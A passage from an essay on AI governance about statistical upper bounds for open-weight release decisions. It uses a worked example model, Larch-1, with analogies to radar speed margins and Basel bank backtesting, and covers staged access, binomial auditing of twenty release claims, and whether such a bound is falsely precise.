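Police speed checks place the gap on the other side of the limit. JCGM gives the example of a radar with a standard uncertainty of 2% on a road with a limit of 100 km/h. To be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, officers should issue a ticket only at a measured speed of about 107 km/h or more, which protects drivers from wrongful fines. A policy of publishing weights unless somebody proves the model dangerous uses the same kind of gap, although here wrongly publishing a model is a worse mistake than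 wrongly withholding one.

A rule for open weights could have three outcomes:

| Result | What follows |
|---|---|
| The bound is at or below the threshold | The developer may publish the weights |
| The bound is above the threshold, but the forecast is below it | The developer keeps the weights and does more tests if they could close the gap, or else offers staged access |
| The forecast is at or above the threshold | The developer doesn't release the weights |

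Larch-1 has the middle result. More testing makes sense only if it could change the outcome, and the developer can calculate beforehand whether it could. With a forecast of 50, the combined standard deviation would have to fall from 8.06 to 6.08, and removing the question error would not reduce it enough. If tests on smaller models of the same family cut the family error from 6 points to 2.5, the bound would fall to 59.8. But those tests could also raise the forecast. If it rose to 53, the bound would be 62.8 and the weights would stay private.

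The developer should fix the number of further rounds in advance and use all the results. Suppose a model's true best score is just above the threshold, and each estimate has a 5% chance of wrongly putting it below. A developer that makes five independent estimates and keeps the most favourable one has a 23% chance of publishing.

Staged access is useful when testing can't close the gap. Thinking Machines describes starting with a small group that uses the model through an interface, then allowing monitored public use, and possibly releasing the weights at the end. Hosted fine-tuning, described earlier, comes in between. During these stages, defenders can look for weaknesses and repair them, which may lead the experts to raise the threshold. The experts, not the developer, should make that change. Tse and colleagues also list controlled downloads for approved users, but a single leak would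 make the weights public, so a developer should apply the full rule before offering such downloads.

A decision not to release the weights need not be permanent, because society's defences may improve in the meantime. If the developer releases them and the bound turns out to be too low, Tse and colleagues expect the response to come from parties other than the developer, such as hosting platforms and other companies that use the model.

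### Auditing twenty claims

One failed bound says little about a developer, since a 95% bound should fail one time in twenty. An auditor can learn more by collecting many claims and counting the exceedances. If 20 independent bounds each hold with a probability of 95%, the chance of at least k failures is

$$P(X \ge k) = \sum_{i=k}^{20}\binom{20}{i}\,0.05^{\,i}\,0.95^{\,20-i}.$$

The table compares these chances with those for a developer whose bounds really fail 20% of the time.

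| Failures among 20 claims | Chance if 5% should fail | Chance if 20% really fail |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 64% | 99% |
| At least 2 | 26% | 93% |
| At least 3 | 7.5% | 79% |
| At least 4 | 1.6% | 59% |
| At least 5 | 0.3% | 37% |
| At least 6 | 0.03% | 20% |

Four or more failures are strong evidence that the bounds are too low, but three or fewer are only weak evidence that they are right. A developer whose bounds fail at four times the stated rate would still have a 41% chance of three or fewer failures. That chance rises to 87% if they fail at twice the stated rate.

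Bank supervisors run a similar audit. Each day a bank states a loss that it should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred, and supervisors count the exceptions over 250 days. Under the international rules in the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, up to four exceptions put the bank in a green zone, five to nine in an amber zone, and ten or more in a red zone. For other sample sizes, supervisors should calculate the boundaries from binomial probabilities like those above, according to the Saudi central bank's *Statistical considerations in defining the backtesting zones*. An accurate bank has a 0.03% chance of landing in the red zone, and the equivalent threshold for twenty release claims is six failures. An auditor of open weights should probably act at four, since each failure may mean that a dangerous model is permanently in circulation.

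The calculation assumes that the claims fail independently, but releases are less independent than trading days. Suppose the twenty claims fall into four groups of five, and a new class of recipe breaks either all the bounds in a group or none. Four or more failures would then occur 18.5% of the time even if the probability stated for each bound were correct. An auditor should therefore check whether the failures share a cause and date before blaming the developer's method, although a shared cause would not make the public any safer.

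Developers will also argue about which results count. The Basel Committee's *Application guidance* discusses a similar dispute, in which a bank's actual loss can exceed its limit without any fault in the method, because the loss includes trades made after the bank calculated the limit. The rules have banks keep two counts of exceedances, one for actual losses and one for the losses they would have made with unchanged positions, and supervisors use the larger count. An auditor of release claims could likewise keep two separate counts, one of exceedances by recipes the statement covers, to test the developer's statistics, and one of exceedances by any recipe, to see how often the developer's exclusions mattered.

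A bound can also go unchallenged because nobody has tested the fine-tunes. Casper and colleagues write that the infrastructure to evaluate thousands of open-weight models is still missing. The banking rules count a day with missing data as an exception. If auditors similarly treated an unexamined release claim as a failure, developers would have a reason to pay for the tests. For each claim, the auditor could test a fixed number of the strongest public fine-tunes and one fine-tune of its own, then use new questions to retest any model that scores above the bound.

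If a developer's past bounds have failed, its next margin should be larger. Banks with ten or more exceptions face a multiplier of 2.00 in their capital requirement instead of 1.50, an increase of a third. A release margin might need to grow by more. If four failures in twenty mean that a developer's 95% bounds actually cover 80%, its margins should nearly double, assuming normally distributed errors. For Larch-1, this would raise the margin from 13.3 points to about 26, and the bound to 76.

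### Is a bound of 63.3 falsely precise?

A sceptic could say that nobody knows how well strangers will fine-tune a model over two years, so a bound with a decimal place only makes a guess look scientific. The decimal place is indeed meaningless, because the standard deviation of 6 points between families would typically be estimated from a handful of families. With six families, as calculated earlier, the true standard deviation could plausibly lie between 3.7 and 14.7 points, and the bound for Larch-1 between 60.7 and 75.7.

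A developer that refuses to give a number still has to decide whether to release the weights, and that decision implies a view about how far the model is from the threshold. If it writes only "low risk", nobody can tell whether it meant a 1% or a 20% chance of crossing the threshold, or count its mistakes afterwards. The Basel Committee admits that its test can't reliably separate accurate from inaccurate models of banks' risk, but still prefers a clear, imperfect framework to one that depends purely on judgement.

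Some numbers in the statement, such as the 20% for new methods, are judgements. JCGM points out that an estimate based on judgement can be as reliable as one based on a few observations, since even a standard deviation calculated from ten measurements is uncertain by about 24%. The same guide warns that its methods cannot replace critical thinking and honesty. A developer should mark which numbers it measured and which came from experts, and show how the bound changes under other reasonable values.

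The objection is strongest when people quote the bound without its conditions. A headline that Larch-1 "can't exceed 64%" would omit the budget, the end date and the excluded methods, and some readers would mistake the figure for a measure of harm. The developer can reduce this risk by stating the conditions in the same sentence as the bound.

An imprecise bound can still settle a decision. The whole range from 60.7 to 75.7 lies above the threshold of 60, so the developer should keep the weights of Larch-1 private. If the threshold were 70, the decision would depend on how much families differ, and the developer would need data from more families before it could justify publishing the weights.
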